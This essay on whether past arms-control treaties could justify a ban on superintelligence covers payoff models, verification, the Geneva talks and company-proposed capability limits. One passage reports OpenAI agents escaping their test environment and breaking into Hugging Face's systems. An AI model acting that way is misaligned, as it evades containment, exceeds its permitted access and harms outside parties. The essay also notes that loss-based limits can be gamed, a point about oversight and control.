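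AI has military value too. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic withheld in April 2026 because it could find more than ten thousand weaknesses in supposedly secure networks. Goldstein cites reports that by June, Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, which suggests that the government considers the technology valuable.

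Supporters of a prohibition answer that people could keep this kind of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who thinks people can get the most from AI without superintelligence. On this view, today's AI corresponds to the missiles and submarines that the orbital and seabed treaties did not ban.

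The superpowers, however, could do without orbital bombs because their missiles did the same job better, whereas today's AI would be a much worse tool than a superintelligence that obeyed its owner. The supporters' answer therefore depends on their belief that a superintelligence would not obey. Fry calls it "a power that we could neither understand nor control", and a weapon that its owner cannot command is of little use. Pentagon staff made a milder version of this complaint about orbital bombs around 1960.

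### What the argument has to assume

To treat the earlier bans as a precedent for banning superintelligence, one has to accept roughly the following:

1. The ban would cover systems beyond human control, which do not yet exist, and not AI in general.
2. States do not expect to gain from having such systems.
3. If some states do expect to gain, they do not know who will get there first.
4. A treaty can prohibit these systems and leave the AI that people value free.

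The statement is clearly about superintelligence, but critics can doubt that superintelligence is a separate technology. A country could improve its satellites for decades without accidentally putting a nuclear bomb in orbit, but a company that keeps improving a useful AI model might unintentionally produce something it cannot control. Some companies also plan to use AI to speed up these improvements. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists "building an automated AI researcher" among the aims of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The company says it wants people to remain part of that process.

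Whether states expect to gain depends heavily on how likely they think it is that people would lose control. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an obedient superintelligence would be worth 100 to the state that built it first and would cost its rival 50, while losing control of it would cost each of them 1,000. Suppose also that without a ban somebody will certainly build one, and that the chance of losing control, p, is the same whoever does. A state that is sure of being first expects:

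100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

If p is above about 9 per cent, that is worse than a ban, which leaves everyone at 0. A state with an even chance of being first expects 25 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, so it prefers a ban if p is above about 2.4 per cent. A state that is sure to come second prefers a ban whatever the risk.

Supporters of a ban therefore don't need to show that superintelligence would be useless, because states could rationally give up even an enormously valuable technology if they thought the danger was great enough and their rivals gave it up too. But without a ban, coming first is better than coming second by 150 × (1 − p), so two governments that both fear the technology may still race to build it.

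Public statements suggest that powerful people see both the danger of advanced AI and the benefits of having it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In August 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused part of its development work. Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, describes building smarter AI as "imperative" and says countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

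The type of gain also matters. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AI that could match people across most tasks would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. The leading state might gain a great deal if AI changed the nuclear balance, but even that state could end up worse off if AI mainly helped small groups make terrible weapons.

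Public pressure could also reduce what a government expects to gain. In an American poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who did not support the lack of regulation may have had no opinion. Australian politicians turned against Antarctic mining when they were competing for environmentalist votes, but the poll does not show that AI would decide many people's votes.

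### Who is ahead

The argument from early timing relies on countries being uncertain about who would gain from a technology, and with AI there is little such uncertainty. Goldstein thinks the United States is ahead of China, mainly because American companies have more computing power, but that China is determined to catch up. The American lead is therefore less secure than the superpowers' lead in reaching the Moon in 1979, when they declined to share its resources.

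A supporter of a ban could argue that a leader who expects to be overtaken has good reason to make a deal now. In the example above, a state that drops from a certain lead to an even chance will accept a ban at about a quarter of the risk. However, the leader would give up more under a limit on AI capability than under the orbital ban, which kept both superpowers at zero bombs. It would have to stop at the limit while its rivals caught up.

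The leader would also have to trust its rivals. Some American critics of AI arms control expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat, much as the Joint Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to cheat on an orbital ban in 1962. Goldstein doubts that China would agree to a pause at all and attributes its interest in safeguards largely to a wish to reduce the American lead. American officials would fear losing that lead through an agreement, so China's interest could make them less willing to accept one.

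### Why AI is harder to restrict than most weapons

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient rules on poisoned arrows to the recent ban on cluster munitions. It concludes that success depends on whether states want the restriction and whether it is workable. States weigh a weapon's military value against the suffering or instability it causes. A workable restriction draws a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, includes a way to check compliance, and needs the agreement of only a few states.

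They partly agree with the sceptics. They think bans on extending war to places such as the Moon and Antarctica held only where the line was clear and weapons there had little military value. But they consider it too simple to say states never ban useful weapons. Poison gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them and spoils their aim, yet most states have refrained from using it because of the suffering it causes and the fear of retaliation.

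Scharre and Lamberth were writing about military uses of AI, but several of the difficulties they identified also apply to superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses. A rule of "no AI" would be as impractical as "no industrialization" would have been in the late nineteenth century. States did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets and gas, so Scharre and Lamberth think narrow limits on AI are possible.

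Inspection is harder than for most weapons because an AI-guided missile can look identical to an ordinary one. Even if inspectors examined the software, a state could change it after they left. Scharre and Lamberth also think that acting early both helps and hurts the chances of a ban. No armed force depends on the new weapon yet, but governments don't know how much they would be giving up, and many armed forces expect AI to transform war.

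Their paper is now out of date on the size of the payoff. In 2022 they thought it unclear whether large-scale computing for AI research was worth its cost. In Asia Times, a signatory of the 2025 statement describes superintelligence as a goal backed by hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of that money may be wasted, but whether a ban is acceptable depends on how valuable people expect the technology to be.

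The same paper contains the best answer that supporters of a ban have to the problem of inspection. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few factories, so governments could perhaps track the chips instead of the software. American officials reasoned similarly in 1963, when they expected to detect a large force of orbital bombs by counting satellites.

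Anthropic is less optimistic. In a June 2026 report that Goldstein quotes, it warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". It also pointed out that the inspection system for an earlier treaty on nuclear missiles had taken decades to build. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, so a limit on chips that is low enough today may be too high in a few years.

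### Drawing the line

The treaties on orbit and the seabed banned nuclear weapons by location. A warhead that was legal on a missile in a silo was illegal in orbit, so the superpowers could keep the weapons they valued without arguing about how powerful those weapons were. Cloning is a closer comparison for AI because reproductive and research cloning begin with the same steps. But reproductive cloning also requires a doctor to place the embryo in a womb, and no comparable single step turns a permitted AI model into a superintelligence.

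Scharre and Lamberth think early rules work better when they concern a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details, as the ban on blinding lasers does. Such a rule might help with AI, since some companies openly say they are pursuing superintelligence. But they could stop saying so and continue the same research to improve their products.

The Future of Life Institute's statement leaves these problems to whoever would write the treaty, and does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Its supporters can reasonably answer that a public appeal is not a treaty text, and that governments agreed in principle to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit more than three years before they signed the Outer Space Treaty. But the superpowers had said they did not intend to deploy such weapons even before that agreement in principle.

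### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons since 2013. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which states added the ban on blinding lasers in 1995. The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the decision grew weaker during the week. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. At about two o'clock on the last morning, delegates were considering a text under which states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both terms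 were gone, and on 21 November states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Governments will start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, with 2028 as the target, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding or prohibit anything. Ziegler (2026) emphasizes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that there is no mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement". The parties decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text later.

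In Geneva, states could not agree even to negotiate about a much narrower use of AI, and critics of the proposed ban on superintelligence see this failure as a discouraging example. But Geneva is no longer a good test of a preemptive ban, because armies already use AI to help choose targets. Once that had happened, resistance was to be expected whether the sceptics' view or the argument from timing is correct.

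Supporters of the ban can also point out that an autonomous weapon is useful to the army that owns it, while a superintelligence beyond anyone's control would be useful to nobody. This distinction is fair, but whether it persuades governments depends on whether they expect to lose control. A non-binding agreement may also be worth more than Tegmark suggests. Scharre and Lamberth found that fear of retaliation mattered more than an agreement's legal status, which made little difference to whether states kept it.

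### Limits proposed by AI companies

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with companies having to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

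OpenAI's proposal sets successive thresholds, so it resembles the abandoned Antarctic mining convention more than the ban that replaced it. It is open to the same objection as the convention, that a licensing system will eventually grant a licence. OpenAI could answer that the 2025 statement would also allow superintelligence once its conditions were met. But the statement would prohibit all work on superintelligence until scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let development continue up to each threshold.

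Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to give a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the words that actually come next, and:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity allowed. This would give companies the kind of clear line that Scharre and Lamberth consider essential.

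Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing practice tasks well. This can make a model much better at science or programming without affecting its pretraining loss. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Similarly, a ban on bombs in orbit still allowed a Soviet missile that stopped short of a full circuit.

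Other measures might be harder to avoid. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such access would be far more intrusive than anything the superpowers accepted for satellites in 1967, but so far it is one company's voluntary plan.

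These proposals complicate the claim that AI is too profitable to restrict, because they come from companies that profit from it. The sceptics' best answer is that the companies want limits that would also bind their competitors, leave their current products alone and rise over time. Each company would give up little at first, as the sceptics would predict. Supporters can reply that a limit has to start that way, because companies are more likely to accept it before they have a more powerful model to sell. Most of the cost would come later, if a company reached a threshold with a valuable model and could not show that the model was safe.
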